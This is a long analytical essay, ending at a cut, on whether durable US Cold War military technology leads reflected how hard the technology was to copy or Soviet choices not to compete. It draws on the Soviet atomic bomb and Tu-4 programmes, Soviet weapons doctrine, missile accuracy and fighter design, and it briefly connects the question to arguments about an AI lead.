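# Whether durable Cold War technology leads reflected copying difficulty or rivals' choices not to compete

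## Two explanations for a lasting technology lead and how to tell them apart

During the Cold War, the United States led the Soviet Union in several kinds of military technology, and some of those leads lasted for decades. The best-known cases are stealth aircraft, quiet submarines and computers. A lead here means the time between one state putting a capability into service and its rival putting a comparable one into service. Scholars disagree about why the long leads lasted. The Soviet Union may have been unable to copy the technology, or it may not have tried very hard.

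Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, report that the Soviet economy was largest relative to the US economy in 1970, when it reached 57 per cent of US gross national product (GNP, a measure of a country's total output). That figure is a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimate that many economists think far too high. Moscow compensated for its smaller economy by giving its armed forces a bigger share. The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a memorandum with background papers on Soviet defence costs, put that share at about 14 per cent of GNP, against 7 per cent in the United States. It valued Soviet military programmes in 1983 at $235 billion, against American outlays of $204 billion. A general lack of military effort therefore does not explain the Soviet lag, and the question is why particular American leads lasted despite so large an effort.

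The question matters again because of artificial intelligence (AI). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, examines the "durable lead assumption", its term for the belief that an American lead in AI will last. It argues that if the lead will not last, the case for trading safety for speed collapses. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, observes that rivals in earlier technology competitions took years or decades to replicate a discovery. How useful those delays are as a guide to AI depends on what the rivals were doing at the time. The delays would suggest that advanced technology is hard to copy if the rivals were trying and failing to copy it, but would be very little evidence of that if they were building something else.

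### Difficulty and choice

According to the difficulty explanation, a lead lasted because the rival tried, or would have tried, to copy the technology and could not do so quickly. Gilli and Gilli (2019) make the fullest case for it in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, starting from complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each added part can interfere with others. A rival therefore needs laboratories, test ranges, specialised machine tools and a workforce that has already built similar things. Much of the necessary skill is also tacit knowledge, which experienced people and organisations hold and blueprints do not convey. Some of this takes time to build whatever the budget. Shipyard workers, for example, need six to eight years to reach 90 per cent of their best productivity.

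Two Japanese cases show the change that Gilli and Gilli describe. In 1905 the Japanese navy relied mostly on British-made warships, but by 1912–13 it was commissioning battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a leader in high technology and had decades of experience producing weapons jointly with the United States. Yet the F-2 fighter, which it developed from the American F-16, was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much to produce, a result that a shortage of money or access cannot explain.

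The choice explanation holds that a lead lasted because the rival did not make matching it a priority. The technology may have had little place in the rival's doctrine, the official view of how wars will be fought and which forces they require. The rival may have committed its budget elsewhere, or its generals may have preferred many adequate weapons to a few excellent ones. On this view, the rival might have closed the gap quickly had it made doing so a priority.

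Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that the most common objection he and his co-author heard was that where there is a political will, there is a way. He thinks this objection is misplaced, because some production techniques take long experience to master, and greater determination does not shorten that time much. The article adds that political will cannot explain the Soviet failure to cope with American military technology from the late 1970s onward. This last claim is weaker than the rest, because it counts against the choice explanation only if Soviet leaders tried to match those technologies, and the article's two case studies, imperial Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighters, cannot show whether they did. Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) also dispute the general thesis in *Correspondence*, a response published in the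 same journal.

### Three further possibilities

Some long leads fit neither explanation well, possibly because the rival did not know it was behind. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that observers can recognise a trend only after it has been under way for several years. They study the Soviet economy, whose performance worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. Worried remarks about declining Soviet power fill the records of the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, from 1980 to 1982. The lag was around five years, even though Soviet officials could see the economy all around them. It could be longer for a secret weapon, because the rival must first learn that the weapon exists. An outside observer would see no programme and no spending in either case, and so could mistake ignorance for a choice not to compete.

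The leaders may also have wanted the technology and ordered it from institutions that could not deliver it. The CIA's analysts believed that the Soviet Union had trouble turning research into weapons. Armed services can also be an obstacle. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost and on how much it disrupts the organisation that adopts it, for instance by threatening the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it was the best in the world with battleships, it at first imagined carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. It missed the innovation of using carriers as mobile airfields, which the Japanese and American navies adopted.

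Gilli and Gilli would count much of this as difficulty, since they treat organisational skill as part of what makes copying hard. Separating technical obstacles from organisational ones still helps in judging how another rival would fare. The next rival will also face any obstacle that lay in the technology, but may avoid one that lay in Soviet ministries and factories if its own are different.

Finally, the rival may have understood and wanted the technology but chosen not to compete because competing cost too much. This case is the hardest to classify because it fits both main explanations.

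### Why a choice depends on its price

Suppose a technology is worth V to the rival, and matching it would cost C, including whatever the rival would have to give up. The rival starts a programme if V is greater than C. If it doesn't start one, V may be low because the technology has no use in its doctrine, or C may be high because the technology is hard to make. A state that values a technology at 10 billion roubles will not pursue it at a cost of 15 billion, but will pursue it at a cost of 5 billion, even if its doctrine stays the same. The leadership makes a choice in both cases, and the difficulty of copying influences that choice.

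Soviet debates of the 1980s show how the two explanations overlap. By the early 1980s, Brooks and Wohlforth write, senior officers were calling for a crash programme in new military technologies, on the scale of the 1950s effort on thermonuclear weapons and missiles. General M. A. Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, later recalled a plan to merge research facilities, build new ones and put the best scientists to work on microelectronics. These officers wanted to compete. But the 1950s effort had coincided with the Soviet economy's best years relative to its rivals, and by the 1980s growth had stalled. In October 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the Politburo that a new round of the arms race was "beyond our capabilities" and that the Soviet Union would lose it.

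That remark is limited evidence. Gorbachev was speaking of the arms race as a whole, and he was arguing for a retreat from it, which gave him a reason to make the alternative look bad. Still, a leader who declines a race because he expects to lose is choosing not to compete because of the difficulty he expects.

American analysts at the time could not separate the two explanations either. In papers from 1985, the CIA reported that Soviet defence costs had grown more slowly between 1976 and 1982 than before, but said it was "not sure why". It pointed to unexpected technical problems with the next generation of weapons, economic trouble such as transport bottlenecks, and decisions made in Moscow. A draft report for a NATO committee, attached to the same memorandum, judged it likely that Soviet leaders had made those decisions because they recognised the technical and economic problems. If so,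 they chose the slowdown partly because of technical difficulty.

A rival's choice not to compete also depends on what its leaders think copying would cost. Leaders who overestimate that cost will leave alone a technology they could have matched. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* separates the measured burden of defence from the leadership's sense of what it was giving up, because the political effect might differ from the economic one in both size and direction.

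A rival may choose not to compete because it does not want the technology, or because it wants the technology but will not pay for it. In the first case, it may close the gap soon after it changes its mind. In the second, it may close the gap when it grows richer or when copying gets cheaper, and changing its mind before then makes little difference.

### What to look for

The two main explanations lead to different expectations about four things that a historian can observe, at least in principle.

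| What to observe | If copying was too difficult | If the rival chose not to compete |
|---|---|---|
| When the rival started | Soon after it learned of the leader's system | Late or never, although it knew of the system |
| What it spent | A great deal, with first call on skilled people and materials | Little, while other forces received the money |
| What it achieved once it started | Long delays, failures or clearly inferior versions | A comparable system fairly soon after serious work began |
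| Whether it built a counter or a copy | A counter alongside a struggling copy, or after abandoning one | A counter from the outset, because that met its needs |

Real cases are rarely as clear as the table. A late start can reflect ignorance of the technology as well as a choice not to compete, so the start date is weak evidence without some indication of what the rival's intelligence services knew. Heavy spending with poor results can come from weak institutions as well as difficult technology. Institutions are less likely to be the problem if the same country managed other projects of similar complexity, and the technology is probably the problem if other countries also failed at it.

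Results after a serious start are the most informative of the four because they are the only direct observation of copying. Mauro Gilli's favourite example is China's jet engines. He told Gady in 2019 that China had worked on one class of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines over the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests for reasons its engineers could not find. It is hard to attribute these failures to lack of interest when China started so early and spent so much.

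Counters are the most ambiguous evidence. A counter is a system that defeats the leader's weapon without reproducing it, as an anti-ship missile does to an aircraft carrier. Mauro Gilli grants that counters often cost far less than the weapons they are meant to defeat, so a state that could build a copy might still prefer a counter. But a counter only cancels the leader's advantage. A country that wants to send air power across an ocean still needs something like a carrier, so if it builds only a counter, that is better evidence that copying was difficult. Counters also don't always save money. In the same interview, Gilli said that the American B-1 bomber had pushed the Soviet Union into extremely expensive air defences. If a rival spends more on a counter than the leader spent on the original, saving money doesn't convincingly explain why the rival didn't build a copy.

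### A worked example

An invented case shows how to take a lead apart. The leader fields a new system in year 0. The rival begins a serious programme to match it in year 20 and fields a comparable system in year 32. The lead is 32 years, and it has two parts:

lead = start delay + effort time

32 years = 20 years + 12 years

The start delay is the time between the leader fielding the system and the rival starting a serious programme, meaning one that is funded and has high priority. The effort time is the time from the start of that programme until the rival fields its own version. Quoting only the 32-year gap would make copying seem to take almost three times as long as it did once the programme began.

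The 20 years are not a clean measure of choice, because they may include time when the rival did not know about the system, or knew about it but was put off by the price. The 12 years are not a clean measure of difficulty either.

A late starter knows that the technology can be built. Gilli and Gilli note that imitators can also avoid the innovator's mistakes and stay out of technically impossible projects. A rival that starts in year 20 can also draw on two more decades of general progress in materials, electronics and computing. Suppose this rival takes 12 years, but would have needed 18 if it had started in year 0. Waiting 20 years to start then lengthened the lead by 14 years, from 18 to 32.

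Budgets differ as well. Twelve years of work by a small team implies something very different about a technology than twelve years of a national crash programme. More money would probably have shortened the small team's work a good deal, but it might have done little for the crash programme if that was already waiting for people to gain experience.

The leader also keeps improving its technology. Suppose it fields a much better version in year 15, and the rival matches the original in year 32. That ends the lead as first defined, but the rival is already 17 years behind on the newer version and has yet to match it. If the rival aims at the newer version from the start, its job is harder, and its effort time no longer measures how hard the original was to copy. Two careful analysts could therefore report different leads from the same facts, depending on what they accept as "comparable".

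All of this assumes that the rival tried. If the rival never starts the programme of year 20, and by year 40 has nothing in service or under development, the lead is 40 years and growing, but there is no effort time to measure. Copying might have taken five years or fifty, and the length of the lead is equally compatible with both. An abandoned programme is more useful. If the rival worked in earnest for ten years and then gave up, the effort time at that level of funding was more than ten years, though nobody can say how much more.

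The recorded effort times are probably also biased toward easier technologies, because states are more likely to start projects that they expect to finish. An average over successful copies would therefore make copying look quicker than it is. For a technology that the rival never attempted, the only evidence is indirect, such as how the rival fared with the component technologies, what its own engineers thought the job would take, and how long another country needed when it did try.

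## 1945 to 1955: what happened when Moscow put copying first

At the end of the Second World War, the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin ordered his engineers to match two American weapons as fast as they could: the atomic bomb and the B-29 long-range bomber. Because he was clearly committed to both, the time each programme took is about as good a measure as the Cold War offers of how long copying took once a rival was determined to do it. Both programmes also had unusual help. Spies supplied a description of the bomb, and three working B-29s had landed on Soviet soil. The two programmes therefore probably show how fast a top-priority effort could go in good conditions, and a typical programme would have been slower.

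### The atomic bomb

Soviet leaders knew about Western work on a bomb long before they made their own a priority. In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. An intelligence officer quoted by the Carnegie Corporation (1995) blamed the same suspicion for the lack of urgency that lasted into 1945. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, but by Holloway's estimate it still had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945.

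Stalin responded to the destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 by signing an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) on 20 August. It gave a committee under Beria control of atomic research, uranium prospecting, a new processing industry and the bomb. Other organisations needed special permission to interfere in the work or even ask about it. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 showing that more than 600,000 people were involved, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by a veteran of that industry, Holloway (2004) adds that many of the building workers were prisoners.

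The uranium work employed so many people because the Soviet government did not know in August 1945 where it would get any uranium. A search party found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, said this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Most of the early supply then came from poor ore mined in Eastern Europe. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the high-grade ore under American control was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. The first production reactor held roughly 125 tons of uranium, which would require 250 tons of ore at 50 per cent but 12,500 tons at 1 per cent.

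The reactor turned a small part of this uranium into plutonium, the bomb's explosive material. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, gives the sequence. The reactor, in the Urals, first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and reached full power 12 days later. The fuel stayed inside for about 100 days and cooled in a pool for another 30 to 40, after which chemists could extract about 100 grams of plutonium from each ton. The separation plant started up in December 1948, according to *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (1993). By January 1949 cooling water was leaking into the graphite core so often that the operators shut the reactor down and relined every channel, which took until 26 March. Holloway remembered a stoppage of a year, which doesn't fit Diakov's dates. The plant produced its first plutonium metal on 16 April 1949. The bomb exploded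 at a test site in Kazakhstan only 19 weeks later, on 29 August, so the supply of plutonium probably set the date.

The design came largely from espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warned Soviet intelligence that plutonium gives off stray neutrons, which would set off the simplest kind of bomb too early and waste most of its force. Soviet scientists could not yet have discovered this, because they had no plutonium to measure. The Americans solved the problem by surrounding a plutonium core with explosives that crush it from all sides at once. Beria received a detailed plan of this bomb in October 1945, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told The Independent that his team had been working on its own design but decided to build one it already knew would work.

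How much time this saved is still disputed. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, not Soviet physicists, was responsible for the bomb. Holloway thinks the physicists could have built one without the intelligence, but more slowly. The dates suggest that stolen plans did not make the industrial work quick. The United States took two years and seven months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first test. The Soviet Union, which first ran an experimental reactor in December 1946, took two years and eight months. Any time the plans saved at this stage was lost to the difficulties of Soviet industry.

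The effort time from Stalin's edict to the test was four years and nine days. The test did not put a weapon into service, however, and a Soviet aircraft first dropped an atomic bomb on 18 October 1951. Measured to that drop, the effort time was just over six years. The programme also ran well behind schedule, since Kurchatov had at first promised a bomb in 1947. The other route to a bomb, through highly enriched uranium, produced no material until 1951.

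The hydrogen bomb gives some idea of how fast the Soviet programme moved without a proven design to copy. Stalin ordered the bomb in February 1950, within weeks of President Harry Truman's announcement that the United States would build one. Counting from early 1950, the Americans took two years and nine months to test a two-stage device, in which a fission bomb ignites separate fusion fuel, in November 1952. The Soviet Union took five years and nine months, testing its own in November 1955. Fuchs had passed on an early American concept, but Holloway concludes that Soviet physicists found the two-stage design themselves. A working American blueprint might have saved them the time they first spent on a different design, which they tested in 1953. This is only one comparison, and an aircraft could carry the Soviet bomb tested in 1955, unlike the American device of 1952.

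### The Tu-4 bomber

The United States refused every wartime Soviet request for heavy bombers, and by 1945 the Soviet air force had only about 32 serviceable four-engine aircraft, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* In 1944, three B-29s made emergency landings at Vladivostok, and Soviet authorities kept them. On 22 June 1945 Stalin launched a programme to copy the B-29 exactly. He gave the designer Andrei Tupolev two years to do it and cancelled the long-range bomber Tupolev was already designing.

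Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept the second on the ground for reference and flew the third. They measured, photographed and numbered each of about 105,000 parts, then assigned it to a team to reproduce. A thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. The engineers also had to find out what each part was made of. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) reports that the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially hard.

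An exact copy was impossible. The B-29's metal skin had a standard thickness of 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 millimetres), and Soviet mills could not produce sheet of that size. Using the next thickness up throughout would have added weight, and using thinner sheet would have weakened the structure, so the engineers worked out how strong each part had to be and chose a Soviet sheet to suit, between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. The finished aircraft was only about 1 per cent heavier than the original.

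More than 900 factories and institutes took part. Each ministry had to name a senior official, often a deputy minister, to explain any late or faulty part to Beria. Design work took the first year and production took the second, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a report on a Smithsonian investigation.

The team did not copy every part of the B-29. It used a Soviet engine of similar power, descended from engines that Soviet factories had built under American licence, and replaced the machine guns with Soviet cannon. No Soviet factory could make tyres big enough, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus. But the engineers did reproduce the fire-control system, which used analog computers to aim the guns remotely, although Western observers had thought Soviet industry could not build one.

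The first Tu-4 left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. The type became fully operational in 1948 and 1949, and the Soviet Union built about 850. Early aircraft suffered from overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing-gear failures, though the first B-29s had bad engines too. The Tu-4 could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight. Jet aircraft soon made it obsolete, and by 1954 the air force was dismantling the fleet.

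| | Atomic bomb | Tu-4 |
|---|---|---|
| American original first used in war | August 1945 | June 1944 |
| All-out Soviet programme began | 20 August 1945 | 22 June 1945 |
| First Soviet test or flight | 29 August 1949 | 19 May 1947 |
| First airdrop, or operational service | 18 October 1951 | 1948–49 |
| Start delay | 2 weeks | About 1 year |
| Effort time to first test or flight | 4 years | 1 year 11 months |
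| Effort time to airdrop or service | About 6 years | About 3 to 4 years |
| Lead, to airdrop or service | About 6 years | About 4 to 5 years |

### How much priority alone could achieve

One objection to using these cases as a baseline is that money, labour and fear were enough to copy the simpler weapons of the 1940s, whereas later weapons have become too complex to copy. Evidence since 1991 tests the claim about later weapons. Parts counts partly support the objection. The B-29 had about a third as many parts as Gilli and Gilli's figure for a combat aircraft of the 2010s, but more than their figure for one of the 1950s. It was therefore very complex for its time, unless Soviet engineers counted parts differently from Gilli and Gilli.

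The usual reply is that these weapons did not look simple to contemporaries. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years, and that Truman thought it would never succeed. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) mentions scientists who expected a bomb in 1952 and others who expected it in 1970, and credits the US Air Force with getting the date right. Five days before the Soviet test, the CIA repeated its estimate that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

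These forecasts are weaker evidence of difficulty than they look, because much of the error came from misjudging Soviet resources. In 1947 the CIA learned that a German chemical plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use outside nuclear work, and the shipments implied a large output of uranium metal. Steury writes that the analysts discounted the shipments because they trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed too little ore.

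Forecasts for particular plants also overestimated the time needed, but by far less than Groves did. In June 1945 the president of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium works, told officials that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, even with the basic plans. The Soviets took three years and four months from Stalin's edict. A vice president of Union Carbide expected a plant for enriching uranium by gas diffusion to take at least ten years, and the first highly enriched uranium came after about six. On the Soviet side, Kurchatov expected to finish two years sooner than he did. People who knew the work in detail seem to have thought it hard but possible within a decade or so.

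The resources these programmes used are better evidence of how difficult the weapons were to build than people's predictions. The B-29 cost the United States about $3 billion, more than its atomic bomb project, and the Soviet bomb effort used hundreds of thousands of workers in a country that had just lost some 26 million people. Neither weapon was simple by the standards of the 1940s, but this doesn't show whether the same methods would work on the weapons of the 1970s.

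Priority would be less likely to work where the task depended on experience that the country lacked. More people can dig ore, draw parts and build factories faster, and much of the work on the Tu-4 and the bomb was of this kind. The skills that take years to build were largely in place already. Soviet nuclear physics had been strong since the 1930s, and the engine makers had long practice with American designs. Where a skill was missing, the Tu-4 team bought the part abroad or changed the design, and the bomb's designers took the plutonium route while enrichment lagged. With priority, a country that had a proven model and most of the core skills closed these gaps in two to six years. Neither case shows much about how long a rival without those advantages would need.

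Some of the speed also came from a disregard for people that few governments could repeat. The plutonium separation plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River from its first month of operation. The historian Kate Brown writes that site managers cut corners on training, safety and radiation monitoring as they rushed to produce the first bomb cores. A programme with the same budget but without prison labour, secret police or the dumping of radioactive waste into rivers would probably have taken longer.

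## 1950s to 1980s: Soviet doctrine, budgets and the preference for numbers

The atomic bomb and the Tu-4 were exceptions. Most Soviet weapons came from a more cautious system that produced simple designs in large numbers and improved them gradually. This habit is the best general argument that durable American leads reflected Soviet choices not to compete. A long American lead in tank electronics, for example, may only mean that Soviet planners did not think the electronics were worth the money.

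### How Moscow decided what to build

The Politburo made the final decisions on major weapons, with advice from the Defence Council, a small group of Politburo members and senior military and foreign policy officials. The General Staff, the central planning body of the armed forces, ruled on each service's requests and usually prevailed. Lepingwell (1988), in *Organizational and Bureaucratic Politics in Soviet Defense Decisionmaking*, studied four decades of the Soviet air defence forces and found only one case in which their persistent lobbying reversed a General Staff decision.

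Nine ministries ran the research institutes, design bureaus and factories. *The Icarus Illusion* (Black, 1986), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes how this worked for aircraft. The institutes tested materials and components and published handbooks of the ones they approved. A design bureau, such as Mikoyan and Gurevich's, which designed the MiG fighters, picked from the handbooks and avoided anything the factory could not make or would struggle to obtain. Military officers stationed at the factory could reject poor work, a power that Soviet civilian customers rarely had. The arrangement produced dependable weapons but gave designers little reason to ask for anything new.

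The leadership also fixed a weapon's technology early. The National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984) reproduces the summary of a secret joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, which found that strict schedules effectively froze a weapon's technology once development began. A new system then took nine to 12 years to reach service. The estimate also put the technology available for new Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's. A weapon authorised in 1983 would therefore have used technology equivalent to the West's in about 1978 and entered service between 1992 and 1995, when that technology was 14 to 17 years old.

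Frequent upgrades made up for some of this. Moscow approved them almost routinely and fielded a new or significantly modernised weapon of each type every five to ten years. It moved computer technology into weapons about six years faster than the United States, so a ten-year lag in the laboratory would have shrunk to about four years in the field.

Larger changes in Soviet weapons needed an order from the leadership. In *Innovation and the Arms Race*, Evangelista finds that American innovations began with researchers and military officials, while Soviet ones began with leaders responding to foreign developments. Leaders who wait for a foreign weapon before ordering their own start late, even when they want to compete.

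### The case for numbers

*The Process of Soviet Weapons Design* (Alexander, 1978), a paper from the American research institute RAND Corporation, found that Soviet tanks, ships, aircraft and missiles all had simple designs that shared many parts, changed gradually and aimed at limited performance. The T-62 tank had a manual transmission, no rangefinder and an engine designed 40 years earlier. It cost perhaps a third to a half less than the American M60A1, so the price of 100 American tanks would have bought 150 to 200 Soviet ones.

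During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle in which a force's strength equals the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. An army facing 1.5 times as many tanks therefore needs tanks 2.25 times as good to be equal, and an army facing twice as many needs tanks four times as good. Real battles rarely fit the model, which assumes that every tank can fire at every enemy tank, but it shows why a competent planner could prefer cheaper tanks in larger numbers.

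Soviet doctrine favoured numbers too. Alexander traces this to a Russian tradition of mass armies. Soviet commanders wrote that tradition into doctrine in the late 1920s, and the Second World War reinforced it. In the nuclear age the doctrine called for enough men and equipment to survive nuclear strikes and still fight across a continent. Such a war might have ended before factories could replace the losses, so the weapons already in stock would have mattered most. Large conscript armies also had to be able to operate them. Soviet analysts judged a tank by its effect on the army's rate of advance, while Americans judged it by its chance of destroying an enemy tank. By the Soviet standard, an expensive gunsight was not worth buying if it meant fielding fewer tanks.

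Simple weapons could perform as well as complex ones. American analysts compared a Soviet aircraft engine with an American one of about the same age and performance. The Soviet engine had about 10 per cent as many parts, cost a third as much to produce and needed one-twelfth of the maintenance hours per flight hour. Its thrust-to-weight ratio was slightly better. The analysts thought it an outstanding design and not typical of Soviet engines, so it shows the best that simple design could achieve.

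The MiG-25 interceptor is a more typical example, and harder to interpret. Western analysts examined one after a Soviet pilot landed it in Japan in September 1976. The airframe was mostly stainless steel and aluminium, with little of the titanium that Western designers might have used, and most of the electronics relied on vacuum tubes. The welding was crude but adequate. Powerful engines and large fuel tanks made up for the extra weight, but the aircraft still had a short range and performed badly outside the high, fast flight it was designed for. Intercepting high-altitude bombers did not require more advanced technology, which Soviet industry was also bad at producing. It is impossible to tell from the aircraft alone which of these facts mattered to its designers.

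### Large warheads and poor accuracy

Missiles allow a more exact test, because yield can make up for poor accuracy at a known rate. To destroy a missile silo, a warhead must explode close enough for the blast to break a structure built to withstand it. The distance at which a warhead produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so the area it covers grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. Dividing by the square of the miss distance gives a common measure of a warhead's power against hardened targets:

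K = Y^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

Here Y is the yield in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). CEP, or circular error probable, is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads fall. Halving the CEP multiplies K by four. A designer who can't improve accuracy needs a warhead eight times as powerful to get the same increase, because eight to the power of two-thirds is four.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, published yields and miss distances from Soviet archives for the missiles of the 1970s and 1980s. The Space Review gives figures for the older R-16, some of which went into silos from 1963. Putting them into the formula produces these values:

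| Missile | Yield of one warhead (megatons) | CEP (km) | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-16, early 1960s | 5 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| R-36M, from 1974, version with one warhead | 20 | 0.7 | 15 |
| R-36M, from 1974, version with ten warheads | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| R-36MUTTH, from 1979, version with ten warheads | 0.5 | 0.37 | 4.6 |
| R-36M2, from 1988, version with ten warheads | 0.8 | 0.22 | 18 |

The missile of 1988 carried ten 0.8-megaton warheads, and its greater accuracy made each one slightly more dangerous to a silo than the 20-megaton warhead of the 1970s. At the older missile's accuracy, each would have needed a yield of about 26 megatons to be as dangerous.

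Deployment figures suggest that the Soviet Union used its largest warheads partly to make up for inaccurate missiles. Podvig's tables list 210 Soviet missiles with 20-megaton warheads in 1974 but only 30 from 1980 onwards, by which time more accurate missiles with several smaller warheads had come into service. If the Soviet military had valued enormous yields for their own sake, it would presumably have kept more of the older missiles. Accuracy was not the only reason for the change, because a missile with ten warheads can also attack more targets.

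It is less clear that Moscow had been trying hard to improve accuracy before then. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie argues that the United States got accurate missiles because a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was devoted to extreme precision and the US Air Force wanted to destroy silos, not because technical progress naturally produced them. France and China did not pursue accuracy in the same way, since they had small forces and no realistic prospect of attacking an enemy's missiles. MacKenzie attributes the Soviet approach to German inheritance, different technical preferences and the need to design around weak computers.

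Accuracy also mattered less to Soviet strategy than American analysts assumed. Around 1970, after a dispute so bitter that participants called it the "small civil war", the leadership chose to put multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos where they could survive an attack and be launched in retaliation. Retaliation against cities needs much less accuracy than a first strike against silos.

Better accuracy became a main goal of the programme that began in 1976. By 1979, about three years later, the programme had put missiles into service with little more than half the previous miss distance. The next big improvement took five years, from a decision in 1983 to deployment in 1988. These fairly short times imply that low priority accounted for some of the earlier inaccuracy. But US intelligence believed that the 1979 missiles already had a CEP of 0.22 to 0.28 kilometres, which the Soviet Union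 did not achieve until 1988, so the higher priority improved accuracy less than Washington had feared.

### Evidence that Moscow was trying

NIE 11-12-83 is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the view that rivals chose not to compete. It judged that Soviet leaders had sought military-technical superiority over the West for at least two decades and had recently been spending about twice as much as the United States on military research and development. That work took about half of all Soviet research spending and manpower. The Soviet Union had 150 to 200 new or heavily modernised systems under development at any one time. Yet the return on the investment was low, and the country was still five to 15 years behind in computing.

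The spending figure needs some care because, as Becker and Alexander warn, also writing for RAND, some countries develop weapons more efficiently than others, so higher military spending does not necessarily mean greater capability. Air & Space Forces Magazine made a similar point about the 1970s, when Moscow appeared to have spent three times as much as Washington on strategic nuclear forces. The magazine saw this as a sign of inefficient industry at least as much as of high priority. American agencies had also just overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, so their other estimates from these years call for some caution.

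Even if the true amount was half the estimate, the Soviet Union was still matching American spending on military research from a much smaller economy. According to the National Intelligence Council, Soviet leaders considered cost only in general terms when approving a weapon and worried more about whether the necessary people and materials existed. A tight budget is therefore a poor explanation for the shortcomings of projects the Politburo had approved.

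Soviet leaders also said they cared about technology. In a 1931 speech, Stalin warned, "Those who fall behind, get beaten!" Alexander found echoes of that speech in Party declarations of the 1970s, and Leonid Brezhnev named the 1976 five-year plan the "Plan of Quality". Slogans like these are easy to issue, but they would be an odd choice for a leadership content with quantity alone.

Moscow could have wanted overall superiority and still ignored one field completely. But the estimate reports that Soviet planners judged their own systems against Western ones and followed Western technical directions in most areas. This undermines the idea that they were following a separate path and took little interest in American weapons. Storable liquid fuel for missiles was one of the few fields in which they had successfully taken a different approach.

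### Whether doctrine came before the weapons

The choice explanation also assumes that doctrine determined what designers built. Holloway (1974) notes in *Technology and Political Decision in Soviet Armaments Policy* that people inside and outside the Soviet Union commonly said political leaders closely controlled technological change. If that was true, the features of Soviet weapons should follow from official ideas about war.

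Black tested this on fighter aircraft by comparing the characteristics of the MiG and Sukhoi fighters that had gone into series production since 1945 with the doctrine of each period. Until Stalin's death in 1953, doctrine still treated the Second World War as the model for future wars, and in that war Soviet aircraft had mostly attacked targets on or near the battlefield. An aircraft for that job should fly low and slowly enough for the pilot to find the enemy. The MiG bureau instead made its fighters better suited to higher speeds. From the MiG-15 to the MiG-17 and then the MiG-19, it made the wings thinner and swept them back another ten degrees each time.

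The technology had come from abroad. Soviet forces had captured most of the German aircraft industry, including research on swept wings, and in 1946 Moscow bought 55 jet engines from Rolls-Royce in Britain. Black concludes that fighter design was largely independent of doctrine and appears to have driven it. He gives the later example of the MiG-25, which the bureau had designed to intercept the B-70, a planned American supersonic bomber. The Soviet Union built the MiG-25 even though the United States cancelled the B-70.

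A good objection to the argument about the early MiGs is that they may have met a real military requirement, just not the one Black compared them with. The Soviet Union created a separate air defence service in 1948, the year of an American war plan that, as Lepingwell reports, called for an initial attack with 133 atomic bombs. Such a service needed fast fighters that could climb high, and Black himself describes the early MiGs as air defence fighters. Black also had to reconstruct doctrine from the Soviet writings available to him, and the General Staff's secret plans may have differed.

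But if Black is even partly right, Soviet doctrine is weaker evidence of choice than it looks. Officers who write doctrine after the factories have delivered the weapons will tend to recommend what those factories make well. A historian who reads that doctrine could mistake a limit on Soviet industry for a Soviet preference.

### How much of the preference came from weak industry

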